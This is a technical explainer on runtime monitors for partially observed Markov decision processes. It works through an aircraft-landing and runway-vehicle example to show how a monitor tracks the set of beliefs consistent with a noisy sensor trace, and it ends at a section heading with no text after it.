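# Runtime monitors for partially observed decision processes: tracking the set of beliefs consistent with an observed trace

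## What a runtime monitor has to work out from observations alone

A runtime monitor is a program that reads observations of a running system and reports a risk or raises an alarm. The simplest monitors compare a temperature or a memory counter with a fixed limit. Monitoring is harder when the sensors are noisy, the system behaves partly at random, and some of its behaviour, such as a human driver's decisions, has no assigned probabilities.

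*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gave the first method for systems that combine all three difficulties, and explained it with the example of an aircraft landing. An autonomous aircraft is on final approach to a runway, and a maintenance vehicle may cross in front of it. The aircraft tracks the vehicle with a perception module, software that estimates the vehicle's position from sensor data. The estimate is sometimes wrong.

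In the simplified version, the aircraft passes through three zones, D2, D1 and D0, with D0 closest to the runway. The vehicle can be at one of three positions, R, M or L, and it is very dangerous for it to be at M while the aircraft is in D0. The perception module becomes more accurate as the aircraft gets closer. From far away, it is quite likely to report that a vehicle is on the runway when it is still at R. When the aircraft is in D1, the module outputs M with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is at M, and with probability 1/3 if the vehicle is still at R. Suppose the module outputs R, then R again, then M. The monitor has to estimate from those three readings how risky it is to land, and the aircraft either continues or goes around based on that estimate.

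Torfah's workshop talk *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) traces the example to a challenge problem that Boeing supplied to an assured autonomy programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. A real accident has since followed the same outline. On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York struck a fire truck on the runway, and both pilots died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) page *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). The airport's surveillance system, which tracks aircraft and ground vehicles and should warn controllers of a collision, gave no alert. Investigators said that the truck carried no transponder and that the emergency vehicles behind it were so close that their merging kept the alarm from triggering, according to Funk's Associated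 Press report *NTSB says firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia collision* (2026). The findings are preliminary, but they point to a problem in the information that reached the alarm system.

### Why autonomous systems need monitors

Safety requirements are about the true state of the world, but a monitor has only sensor output. The landing aircraft, for example, must always keep a minimum distance from ground traffic, and the monitor receives only the perceived positions of the vehicles. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in general, such a requirement cannot be translated into one about observations without losing precision. The monitor therefore has to estimate the hidden state.

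Machine learning widens the gap between what a monitor observes and what it has to work out. Self-driving vehicles and robot arms increasingly rely on learned representations of their surroundings, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that explicit descriptions, such as the position and speed of each object, are often unavailable for these systems. Engineers can add modules that recover these descriptions, but the modules introduce their own calibration errors. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) give the example of an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway's centreline. When its neural network misclassifies the aircraft's position, the controller steers based on false information.

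Model checking, the exhaustive analysis of a system's model before deployment, gives a verdict on every execution that the model allows, but the verdict's reliability depends on the model being accurate. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, observes that a model of a poorly known environment may include executions that could never happen in reality, as well as behaviour that can be determined only by running the system, so a purely offline verdict may mislead. Learned perception adds a further problem because, as Scarbro and Mangal stress, the conditions an agent meets in use never exactly match the data behind its model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives runtime monitoring the task of assessing whether the assumptions behind deployment still hold. This includes detecting gradual deterioration, such as when a robot replans more and more often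 but has not yet failed at anything.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a monitor can detect a violated assumption only if the relevant part of the system's state reaches it through some interface. In an example from Bollig, a system normally emits the signal p, and an internal error is invisible from outside. An observer can infer that the error happened if the system then switches to the signal r, but no program can detect the error if the system keeps emitting p.

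*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a statistical version of this for rules that approve or refuse actions. When a safe and an unsafe state look alike to the observer, no rule can reliably refuse an action in the unsafe state and still permit it often enough to be useful in the safe one. Designers can avoid this problem if they can show beforehand that the system never reaches the unsafe state, or if they restrict the system to actions that are acceptable in both states. For the landing aircraft, going around would normally be acceptable in both, though some go-arounds would be unnecessary.

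A monitor reports and leaves the response to someone or something else. A shield, as Scarbro and Mangal define it, intervenes by blocking an agent's proposed action if that action could violate safety. The difference can be small in practice, since an alarm may trigger a backup plan automatically, but reporting to people remains common. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a survey in which 34 developers answered the questions on monitoring. Notifying a human operator was the most common way of handling violations (30%), compared with handing control to the operator (20%) and autonomous action (16%). The sample is small, and the survey covered many kinds of autonomous systems.

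A monitor's report is useful only while there is time to act on it. At LaGuardia, according to Funk, the controller's urgent call for the truck to stop came nine seconds before the crash. A monitor therefore has to produce its estimate quickly, often on modest hardware. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) lists limited time and memory among the main challenges of the field, and adds that the monitor is safety-critical and needs extensive validation.

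### The model behind the monitor

The monitor uses a model of the system and its sensors to infer what it cannot observe. Junges and colleagues chose a Markov decision process. A *state* is a complete description of the system at one moment, for example "aircraft in D1, vehicle at M". Each state offers one or more *actions*. The *transition probability* $P(s,a)(s')$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An initial distribution $\iota$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The *observation function* gives the probability $\mathrm{obs}(s)(z)$ that the sensor outputs the observation $z$ in state $s$.

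The process follows a *path*, an alternating sequence of states and actions $s_0 a_0 s_1 \ldots s_n$ in which every step has positive probability. The monitor receives a *trace*, the sequence of observations $z_0 z_1 \ldots z_n$. For a given path, the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its individual observations, $\mathrm{obs}(s_0)(z_0) \cdots \mathrm{obs}(s_n)(z_n)$. Because of the noise, one path can produce many traces. The monitor's problem is that many paths can also produce the same trace.

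Bollig's monitors handle this ambiguity using only logic. They output "true" or "false" when every execution compatible with the observations gives the same answer, and a question mark otherwise. If the sensor can output any reading in any state, such a monitor could keep returning the question mark throughout the approach. Probabilities let the landing monitor report a degree of risk instead, which requires comparing how likely the possible paths are.

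Here the model is deliberately incomplete. It states what each action does, but it attaches no probability to the choice between actions, and a choice of this sort is what computer scientists call *nondeterminism*. A *scheduler* is a rule that settles all such choices. Given the path so far, it assigns a probability to each available action; it may toss coins, and it may use the whole history. Once a scheduler $\sigma$ is fixed, every path has a definite probability:

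$$\Pr\nolimits_\sigma(s_0 a_0 \ldots s_n) = \iota(s_0) \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \sigma(s_0 a_0 \ldots s_i)(a_i) \cdot P(s_i,a_i)(s_{i+1})$$

Only chance remains at that point, as in a hidden Markov model, which has hidden states and known transition probabilities but no open choices. The scheduler takes the path as its input, not the trace, so it can depend on the true state. This makes it suitable for modeling a driver, who knows where the vehicle is.

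Junges and colleagues leave the driver's choice without probabilities because precise data on how such vehicles move are lacking, so nondeterminism may be the most accurate description available. Bollig mentions unknown environment behaviour and underspecification as standard uses of nondeterminism. Assigning probability 1/2 to each option, even to express ignorance, amounts to claiming that drivers in this position go half the time. A monitor built on that claim would underestimate the danger from a driver in a hurry. If the choice is left open, however, the monitor must allow for schedulers that no real driver would follow, which makes its warnings more pessimistic.

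Junges and colleagues assemble the full process from two smaller ones. The world model covers the aircraft and the vehicle, with actions that reflect whether the aircraft is making progress and whether the vehicle has received a command to wait. The sensor model covers the perception module. It takes the current state of the world as its input; formally, the states of the world are the actions of the sensor. A state of the combined process is a pair $\langle u,s \rangle$ of a world state and a sensor state. Both parts move at the same time and their probabilities multiply:

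$$P(\langle u,s\rangle, a)(\langle u',s'\rangle) = P_{\text{world}}(u,a)(u') \cdot P_{\text{sensor}}(s,u)(s')$$

The sensor's reading depends on both $u$ and $s$. The world state determines the sensor's input, so the only free choices in the combined process are those of the world. The simplest sensor has one internal state and just adds noise. A sensor with two internal states could represent a camera that switches in and out of a degraded mode, but the extra state makes the model larger. In the airport benchmarks of Junges and colleagues, replacing a one-state sensor with a two-state one doubled the number of states from 20,910 to 41,820.

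Scarbro and Mangal similarly separate dynamics from perception. They summarise everything between the true state and the network's output in one table, which gives the probability of each output in each true state. This avoids modelling camera images, which depend on environmental conditions that are extremely hard to describe. The separation lets engineers measure the perception module again, for instance after retraining it, without changing the traffic model.

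Most of these ingredients also appear in the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that acts on incomplete information. In a POMDP the agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden current state. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) defines the belief update from the old belief, the action the agent performed and the observation that followed. The agent knows the action because it chose it. The landing monitor receives the readings but not the driver's choices to wait or go, so a single trace can fit many different distributions over the vehicle's position. The POMDP problem is to find a good scheduler, whereas the monitor has to handle whatever scheduler is in effect.

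### A vehicle beside the runway

A much smaller model keeps these features and is easy to work through by hand. It leaves out the aircraft and has only two states, with the vehicle either Clear of the runway or on the Runway. The driver can *wait* or *go* when the vehicle is Clear, but has no choice when it is on the Runway. The sensor has two readings, "runway" and "clear".

| State now | Action | Next state Clear | Next state Runway | Chance of a "runway" reading in the state now |
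|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | wait | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Clear | go | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Runway | (no choice) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If the driver chooses to go, the vehicle has a one-half probability of getting onto the runway within one time step. Otherwise it is still Clear, and the driver can choose again. The transition and sensor probabilities are known, and only the driver's choice between waiting and going has no probability.

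The vehicle starts Clear, and the monitor has this information. After one step the sensor outputs "runway". After a second step it outputs "runway" again. (In the general definition the initial state produces a reading as well. Here the starting position is known, so a reading at that moment would add nothing.)

Four sequences of positions are possible: Clear throughout; Clear, Clear, Runway; Clear, Runway, Clear; and Clear, Runway, Runway. The sensor errs in both directions, so any of them could have produced the two readings. How likely each one is depends on what the driver did. If the driver waited both times, the vehicle never moved and the sensor was wrong twice in a row, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. The same readings are much more likely if the driver went at the first opportunity.

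Over these two steps, a scheduler is defined by three probabilities: that the vehicle goes at the start, that it goes after having waited, and that it goes again after an attempt that left it Clear. The last two may differ, even though the vehicle is in the same place, because a scheduler may use the history. Without being given any of these probabilities, the monitor has to work out how likely it is that the vehicle is on the runway now, after two "runway" readings, and what to report if the answer depends on the scheduler.

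## Tracking possible states, or a single belief

The monitor has two easy ways to avoid having to know what the driver did. It can ignore all probabilities and list the positions that fit the readings, or it can assume a particular driver and compute a single probability. Either takes little enough computation to repeat after every reading. The general method of Junges and colleagues extends both.

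### Keeping a set of possible states

Without its probabilities, a Markov decision process only distinguishes what can happen from what cannot. The monitor then keeps the set $E(\tau)$ of states that the system could be in after the trace $\tau$. It computes this set from the first observation $z$, and updates it after each further observation:

$$E(z) = \{\, s \mid \iota(s) > 0 \text{ and } \mathrm{obs}(s)(z) > 0 \,\}$$

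$$E(\tau z) = \{\, s' \mid \mathrm{obs}(s')(z) > 0 \text{ and } P(s,a)(s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in E(\tau) \text{ and some action } a \,\}$$

After each new reading, the monitor follows every transition out of the current set of states and discards the states that could not have produced that reading. It checks each transition at most once per update, so the time for a whole trace is proportional to the trace's length multiplied by the number of transitions. The monitor only has to mark each state as possible or impossible, so its memory use is proportional to the number of states and does not grow with the length of the trace.

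In the landing example, suppose the perception module outputs R, then M, then L. The aircraft begins in D2 with the vehicle at R. After the second reading, the aircraft is in D1 and the vehicle is at R or M. After the third, the aircraft is in D1 or D0 and the vehicle is at M or L, which leaves four possible combinations, including the dangerous one, M with D0.

To turn the set into a warning, the monitor needs a *state risk*, a number attached to each state, such as the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps. It reports the highest state risk in the set. When the system has no probabilities, Junges and colleagues prove that this is exactly the worst-case risk, because some sequence of choices is certain to lead to the riskiest state. When the monitor ignores probabilities that the system does have, the result is still a safe upper bound, but it may be far too high. If the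 aircraft always makes progress and the vehicle never receives a command to wait, the probability of the dangerous combination after R, M and L is only 0.0001, but the set would be the same if that probability were 0.49.

State sets are even less useful for the vehicle beside the runway. The sensor can output either reading in either position, and the vehicle can move between the two positions. The set is therefore {Clear, Runway} after the first reading and stays the same whatever the sensor outputs later. State sets are more useful when some readings rule out some states, and some shields use only the set of possible states.

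### Keeping a single belief

Suppose instead that the driver, when Clear, goes half the time. The choice then becomes one more chance event. The vehicle enters the runway in one step with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the model is a hidden Markov model. The monitor can now summarise the whole trace in one belief $b$, which it updates in three steps. It first predicts where the system has moved, using the transition probabilities:

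$$\hat b(s') = \sum_{s} b(s)\, P(s)(s')$$

It then weights each state by the probability that the sensor would output the new observation $z$ there:

$$w(s') = \hat b(s') \cdot \mathrm{obs}(s')(z)$$

Finally it normalises, which means dividing by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{w(s')}{\sum_{s''} w(s'')}$$

If the total is zero, the assumed model could not have produced the trace. For two "runway" readings, the computation runs as follows.

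| Step | Clear | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| Predict | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Weight by "runway" | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Normalise | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Predict | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight by "runway" | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Normalise | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The probability that the vehicle is on the runway is 1/2 after the first reading and 3/4 after the second. After two "clear" readings it would have been 1/8, so the belief distinguishes two situations that have the same set of possible states. The expected risk is the average of the state risks, weighted by the belief.

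The monitor has to store one number per state. Junges and colleagues bound the computing time by the length of the trace multiplied by the number of states and the number of transitions. Exact fractions may need more digits with every observation. If the sensor keeps outputting "runway", the probability of Runway is 45/52 after six readings and 627/724 after ten, although its value has hardly changed. After 500 readings the denominator has more than 140 digits. Junges and colleagues suggest rounding to a fixed precision in a way that never underestimates the probability of any state, so that the errors accumulate only on the cautious side.

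A more serious weakness is that the monitor has to assume how the driver behaves. If the driver always goes when Clear, the same two "runway" readings give a probability of 33/38, or about 0.87, that the vehicle is on the runway. If the driver always waits, the probability is 0 however many times the sensor outputs "runway", because the vehicle never reaches the runway in that model. More readings improve the estimate of the position but do not correct the assumption about the driver. The monitor could treat the driver's habits as part of the hidden state, but it would then need a probability for each possible habit. To avoid the assumption altogether, it must keep a set of beliefs, one for each way the driver might behave.

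### How beliefs entered runtime verification

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Stochastic Systems* (Sistla and Srinivas, 2008) is an early example of monitoring with hidden Markov models. It deals with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, for example that every request eventually gets an answer. A finite trace cannot refute such a property, since the answer may still come. According to *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems* (Wilcox, 2010), Sistla and Srinivas's randomised monitors used counters and timeouts to predict whether the system would satisfy the property. Wilcox objected that such a monitor may reject executions that have not violated anything, and preferred to replace "eventually" with a definite deadline. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Esparza and Fischer, 2025) takes up the same difficulty, starting from the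 fact that three-verdict monitors, like Bollig's, can never confirm many liveness properties.

The properties that Sistla and Srinivas monitored concerned only the system's outputs. Wilcox wanted to monitor requirements on hidden states, such as the condition of a car component that wears out with age. Such requirements often depend on history as well as the present state. A small automaton can track the history by moving to a "violated" state when something forbidden happens, but if that event is hidden, the automaton's state is hidden too.

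Wilcox shows that keeping separate beliefs about the physical system and the automaton gives wrong answers, because the two depend on each other. Suppose the requirement is that the vehicle never enters the runway, and the driver again goes half the time. After the two "runway" readings, the successive beliefs in Clear were 1/2 and 1/4, and multiplying them gives a probability of 1/8 that the vehicle has stayed off the runway throughout. The correct probability is 3/16, because a vehicle that was Clear one step ago is more likely to be Clear now. A monitor could compute this correctly by listing every possible sequence of positions, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the trace.

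Wilcox solves this by keeping one belief over pairs of a physical state and an automaton state. The three-step update then works as before. With $n$ pairs, it takes time proportional to $n^2$ and memory proportional to $n$. *Runtime Verification of Stochastic, Faulty Systems* (Wilcox and Williams, 2010) describes this as Bayesian filtering, the general name for estimating a hidden state by alternating prediction and correction. Wilcox tested the method on a model of a single actuator in a car's lane-keeping system, a much smaller problem than monitoring a whole car.

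### Gaps in the observations

Monitoring slows a program down, so engineers sometimes switch the monitor off for short periods, which leaves gaps in the trace. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, use a hidden Markov model to infer what probably happened in the gaps. They learn the model from complete traces and, like Wilcox, track pairs of a system state and an automaton state.

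Their method extends the forward algorithm, a classic procedure for hidden Markov models that postpones the normalisation. For each state $s'$ it stores $\alpha_t(s')$, the probability of both seeing the first $t$ observations and ending in $s'$:

$$\alpha_{t+1}(s') = \Big(\sum_{s} \alpha_t(s)\, P(s)(s')\Big) \cdot \mathrm{obs}(s')(z_{t+1})$$

In the runway example, the values after two "runway" readings are 3/64 for Clear and 9/64 for Runway. Dividing by their total gives 1/4 and 3/4 again.

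When an observation is missing, the monitor predicts the next state but cannot reweight its belief. A belief of 3/4 in Runway falls to 5/8 after one missing reading and 9/16 after two, and it drifts towards 1/2 with further losses as the old readings become less informative. The automaton for the requirement needs an event to move, so the monitor averages over the events that each state could have produced.

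When the monitor may not know how long a gap lasted, Stoller and colleagues give each gap a probability distribution over lengths and average the resulting beliefs. If one and two missing readings are equally likely in the example, the belief in Runway becomes 19/32, halfway between 5/8 and 9/16. A low-overhead counter that keeps running while the monitor is off can supply the exact length. If the positions of the gaps are also unknown, the method inserts a possible gap at the start of the trace and after every event.

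Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a software model of a Mars rover. The requirement was that each command to the rover eventually succeed, with no failure reported before it did. They generated 200 traces, about half of which violated the requirement, and replaced 47% of the events with gaps. They used half of the traces to learn the probabilities of a six-state model and the other half to test it. They grouped the test traces by predicted probability of success and compared each prediction with the fraction of traces in the group that met the requirement. The average difference was 0.0205, compared with 0.3135 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. The conditions were favourable, however, because the same simulator produced the learning and test traces, and the experimenters used the complete traces to assign each gap to the right command, which a real monitor could not do.

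The method also required so much computation that it undermined its purpose. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, report that the matrix multiplications for handling gaps often took more than ten times as much effort as monitoring the events. One remedy is to compute the matrices in advance and store them in a table, merging entries that are nearly equal. This makes the monitor fast, but greater accuracy requires a larger table, and the designers must know beforehand which distributions of gap lengths can occur.

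Another remedy is particle filtering, which replaces the exact belief with a collection of sample states called particles. The monitor moves each particle at random according to the model, weights it by the new observation, and draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. Using fewer particles makes the filter faster but less accurate. Long gaps in observation scatter the particles, so the monitor needs more of them to cover the states that matter. Systems with many operating modes cause a similar problem, and *Efficient Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a way to simplify the filter by using regularities in how such systems change mode. Bartocci and Grosu also describe "peek events", low-overhead checks of part of the program's state at the end of a gap, which narrow down its possible states.

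Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026), in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, extend the approach to protocols that no finite automaton can describe, such as one in which every item added to a stack must later be removed. They prove that their probabilities match those from the forward algorithm when the protocol comes from a hidden Markov model. Each gap in the trace must stand for exactly one missing event, a stricter rule than that of Stoller and colleagues.

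Their monitor also stores each explanation of the gaps separately, with its history. In one of their examples, two gaps in a row already leave four explanations, with probabilities 0.42, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.09. The forward algorithm avoids this growth by adding together the probabilities of all histories that end in the same state. Ancona and colleagues propose dividing the work among several monitors, and leave for future work an analysis of how much computation it requires.

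### Skipping observations on purpose

A monitor could also choose which events to skip, instead of compensating for gaps afterwards. In *Selective Monitoring*, Grigore and Kiefer (2018) look for the monitor that makes the fewest observations on average while being as likely to reach a definite verdict as one that observes everything. After each observation, their monitor outputs "yes", "no", or the number of events to skip before looking again.

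The monitor tracks which pairs of system state and automaton state are possible. It can safely skip an event if later observations are still certain to lead to a verdict eventually. Grigore and Kiefer call a set of pairs *confused* if even a monitor that observes every later event is not certain to reach a verdict. Their monitor procrastinates, skipping events until one more skip would cause confusion. They prove that when every event identifies the state that the system has entered, this strategy comes as close as desired to the minimum average number of observations. The number of events to skip is then computable in polynomial time and does not depend on the exact transition probabilities. When events do not identify the state, no algorithm can decide in general whether an average of fewer than three observations is enough.

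Grigore and Kiefer applied the method to eleven open-source Java projects, checking that programs never call the function `next` twice without calling `hasNext` in between. In more than 90% of cases, analysis of the code settled the question before the program ran. In the remaining cases, the best monitor needed about half as many observations as one that watched every event until it reached a verdict, though the savings varied widely. These are averages calculated from randomly drawn transition probabilities, so they do not measure how much faster the programs would run.

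The criterion preserves only definite verdicts, and the runway sensor's readings never justify one about where the vehicle is, because either reading can occur in either position. A monitor could therefore skip every reading without losing a definite verdict, even though two "runway" readings can raise the probability of danger to 3/4.

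## The set of beliefs and how an observation updates it

Nobody has chosen an action before the first observation, so at that point every scheduler leads to the same belief. If the first observation is $z$, the belief set $\mathcal{B}(z)$ has a single member, which the monitor finds by weighting the initial distribution and normalising:

$$\mathcal{B}(z) = \{b_z\}, \qquad b_z(s) = \frac{\iota(s)\cdot \mathrm{obs}(s)(z)}{\sum_{s''} \iota(s'')\cdot \mathrm{obs}(s'')(z)}$$

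From then on, the open choices can produce many beliefs. Junges and colleagues define the set for a longer trace by recursion. Take any belief $b$ in the set for the trace so far, $\tau$, and any *action rule* $\rho$, which assigns a probability $\rho(s)(a)$ to each action $a$ available in each state $s$. When the next observation $z$ arrives, the monitor predicts, weights and normalises, as it would for a single belief:

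$$w(s') = \Big(\sum_{s} b(s) \sum_{a} \rho(s)(a)\, P(s,a)(s')\Big)\cdot \mathrm{obs}(s')(z)$$

$$b'(s') = \frac{w(s')}{W}, \qquad W = \sum_{s''} w(s'')$$

The inner sum in the first formula is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when $\rho$ governs the action. The whole expression, $w(s')$, is the *mass* of $s'$, the probability that the system moves to $s'$ and the sensor then outputs $z$. The total mass $W$ is the probability of the reading $z$, given $b$ and $\rho$.

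The new belief set contains every belief that some choice of $b$ and $\rho$ can produce:

$$\mathcal{B}(\tau z) = \{\, b' \mid b \in \mathcal{B}(\tau),\ \rho \text{ is an action rule, and } W > 0 \,\}$$

The action rule may change from step to step and may differ between states, because a scheduler has access to the true state. In the landing example, if the aircraft makes progress after the first reading, R, and the second reading is M, the vehicle is still at R with probability 4/13 and at M with probability 9/13. Suppose the third reading is L. If the aircraft makes progress again wherever the vehicle is, the vehicle is almost certainly at L with the aircraft in D0. If the aircraft makes progress only when the vehicle is at M, the probability of that state is 0.9712, and with probability 0.0287 the vehicle is at M with the aircraft still in D1. The set contains both beliefs.

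The condition $W > 0$ excludes combinations of a belief and a rule that could not have produced the reading. Junges and colleagues formally represent such a combination by a function that is zero in every state. They show that the monitor can ignore this function because it stays zero in all later updates and never yields the highest risk. If every combination is excluded, no scheduler could have produced the trace, so the model must be wrong.

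### Two readings from the runway sensor

For the vehicle beside the runway, an action rule comes down to one number, the probability $g$ that the driver goes when the vehicle is Clear. The vehicle starts Clear, so after one step it is on the Runway with probability $g/2$. A "runway" reading has probability 3/4 there and 1/4 in Clear. The masses are therefore $3g/8$ for Runway and $(2-g)/8$ for Clear, and normalising gives

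$$b'(\text{Runway}) = \frac{3g}{2(1+g)}$$

After the reading, the probability of Runway ranges from 0 for a driver who waits to 3/4 for a driver who goes. With only two states, this probability determines the whole belief, so the belief set is the interval from 0 to 3/4. Before the reading, the predicted probability ranged from 0 to 1/2. The reading widens the interval because it triples the odds of Runway under every scheduler, which raises the upper end but leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

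Let $p$ be the probability of Runway after the first reading, and let $g$ now be the probability of going in the second step. The predicted probability of Runway is $x = \tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)g$, which becomes $3x/(1+2x)$ after another "runway" reading. The extreme values of $p$ and $g$ give four candidates.

| Runway after first reading | Driver's choice if Clear | Predicted Runway | Runway after second reading |
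|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | go | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | wait | 9/16 | 27/34 (about 0.79) |
| 3/4 | go | 11/16 | 33/38 (about 0.87) |

All other values of $p$ and $g$ give results between 0 and 33/38, and together they cover the whole interval. The candidates 3/4 and 27/34 lie inside it, so the monitor can drop them and store only the two endpoints. After two "runway" readings, the probability that the vehicle is on the runway may be anything from 0 to about 0.87, depending on the driver, and the model provides no basis for narrowing that range.

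### One belief for every scheduler

A scheduler may use the whole path, while an action rule uses only the current state. Junges and colleagues show by induction on the trace's length that the recursion still produces exactly the beliefs that schedulers can produce for the trace.

A belief can be turned into a scheduler by listing the action rules that led to it, one per step. The scheduler applies these rules in order, so it needs only the time and the current state. The three-step update computes exactly the belief that this scheduler produces.

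Getting from a scheduler $\sigma$ to a belief takes more work, because $\sigma$ may act differently in the same state after different histories. The proof replaces it at each step with an action rule that averages its choices over all paths $\pi$ ending in that state. Each path counts in proportion to its probability given the trace:

$$\rho(s)(a) = \sum_{\pi \text{ ending in } s} \frac{\Pr_\sigma(\pi \mid \tau)}{b(s)}\; \sigma(\pi)(a)$$

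Here $b$ is the belief that $\sigma$ produces for $\tau$, and it is in the set by the induction hypothesis. The averaged rule assigns each transition the same mass as $\sigma$ does, so the next belief is also in the set.

Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin once and then either always waits or always goes. After the first "runway" reading, the vehicle may be Clear because the driver waited, which has mass 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, or because the driver went without reaching the runway, which has mass 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. The first explanation is twice as likely, so a vehicle that is Clear at this point will go next with probability 1/3. Updating with $g = 1/2$ in the first step and $g = 1/3$ in the second gives a probability of 33/46, or about 0.72, that the vehicle is on the runway. Summing over all the paths gives the same number.

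This driver is equivalent to one drawn at random from a population in which half the drivers always wait and half always go. The belief set includes the belief that results from each such mixture of habits.

The averaged rule reproduces the scheduler's belief about the current state, but it may not reproduce the scheduler's probabilities for whole paths. If a safety requirement depends on the past, engineers have to add the relevant history to the state, as Wilcox did by pairing physical states with automaton states.

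### Normalisation as a projection

If the driver goes half the time, the probability after the first "runway" reading is 1/2, which is higher than 3/8, the midpoint between 0 and 3/4. This is because the reading is itself evidence about what the driver did. Its total mass $W$ is 1/2 if the driver goes and 1/4 if the driver waits. Given the reading, the driver is therefore twice as likely to have gone as to have waited, so the extreme beliefs 3/4 and 0 have weights 2/3 and 1/3, and their average is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The probability would be exactly 3/8 if the driver went one third of the time.

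The effect is easier to see on a graph with the mass of Clear on the horizontal axis and the mass of Runway on the vertical axis. Waiting gives the point (1/4, 0), going gives (1/8, 3/8), and going half the time gives (3/16, 3/16), halfway between them. Normalisation then moves each point outward along a straight line from the origin until its coordinates add up to 1. The "wait" point has less mass, so its coordinates grow by a factor of four, while those of the "go" point double. The halfway point therefore lands at (1/2, 1/2), closer to the normalised "go" point than to the normalised "wait" point.

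Junges and colleagues call this scaling a projection. It keeps all the states in the belief and works like perspective in a photograph of a road, where straight edges stay straight but the halfway point does not appear halfway along. The word "projection" often refers instead to dropping coordinates, which would remove states from the belief and keep every midpoint in the middle.

### Why the belief set stays convex

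A set is *convex* if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. The initial belief set is convex because it has only one member. Junges and colleagues observe that each update preserves convexity, and a short calculation confirms it.

Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be two beliefs in a convex set $\mathcal{B}(\tau)$. Suppose that the action rules $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ turn them into $b_1'$ and $b_2'$, with total masses $W_1$ and $W_2$. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $b = \lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda) b_2$ is also in $\mathcal{B}(\tau)$. Now mix the action rules too, separately in each state, in proportion to the mass that each belief puts there:

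$$\rho(s)(a) = \frac{\lambda\, b_1(s)\,\rho_1(s)(a) + (1-\lambda)\, b_2(s)\,\rho_2(s)(a)}{b(s)}$$

If $b(s)$ is zero, any choice works. In the runway example, let $b_1$ assign probability 1 to Clear, with a driver who waits, and let $b_2$ assign probability 1/4 to Clear, with a driver who goes. In an equal mixture of the two, the driver goes at Clear with probability 1/5 rather than 1/2, because $b_1$ contributes 4/5 of the mass on Clear.

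With this rule, the product $b(s)\,\rho(s)(a)$ is a plain mixture of the two original products. The masses depend linearly on these products, so they mix in the same way:

$$w(s') = \lambda\, w_1(s') + (1-\lambda)\, w_2(s')$$

Dividing by the total mass gives

$$b' = \mu\, b_1' + (1-\mu)\, b_2', \qquad \mu = \frac{\lambda W_1}{\lambda W_1 + (1-\lambda) W_2}$$

The new belief lies on the segment between $b_1'$ and $b_2'$. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, $\mu$ does too, so the update reaches every point on the segment. The new set is therefore convex.

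The final division is a standard operation in optimisation. The University of Michigan course slides *Convex sets* illustrate it with conditional probability, where a convex set of joint distributions gives a convex set of conditional distributions for any one observed value.

Mixing the rules is the step that can fail, because it needs a separate choice in each state and at each step. Suppose that the driver always goes with the same unknown probability $g$, and that the monitor tracks whether a Clear vehicle has been on the runway before. The model then has three states: Clear throughout, Clear again and Runway. After two "runway" readings, $g = 0$ gives the belief (1, 0, 0) and $g = 1$ gives (2/38, 3/38, 33/38). On the segment between these two beliefs, except at the $g = 0$ end, Runway is eleven times as likely as Clear again. But $g = 1/2$ gives (3/16, 1/16, 3/4), in which Runway is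 twelve times as likely. The beliefs for drivers with a fixed $g$ therefore form a curve that is not a convex set. If the monitor allows for all schedulers, the set also includes the belief for a driver who tosses a coin once to choose between $g = 0$ and $g = 1$, and this belief lies on the segment.

Convexity can also fail when other parts of the model are uncertain. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) notes that a convex set of prior distributions and a convex set of conditional probabilities do not always produce a convex set of updated distributions. Scarbro and Mangal, who know their sensor's error rates only as intervals, describe the resulting belief sets as non-convex and attribute this partly to normalisation.

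The convexity of the exact belief set depends on whether the unknown error rates must stay the same over time. Normalisation alone cannot make the set non-convex, because it maps segments to segments. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish a fixed but unknown table of error rates from one that may vary within the intervals at every step, and they use the varying version for their shield. Unlike a fixed table, a varying one lets the monitor mix the error rates state by state, just as it mixes the driver's choices, so the exact belief set is convex.

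### Storing only the vertices

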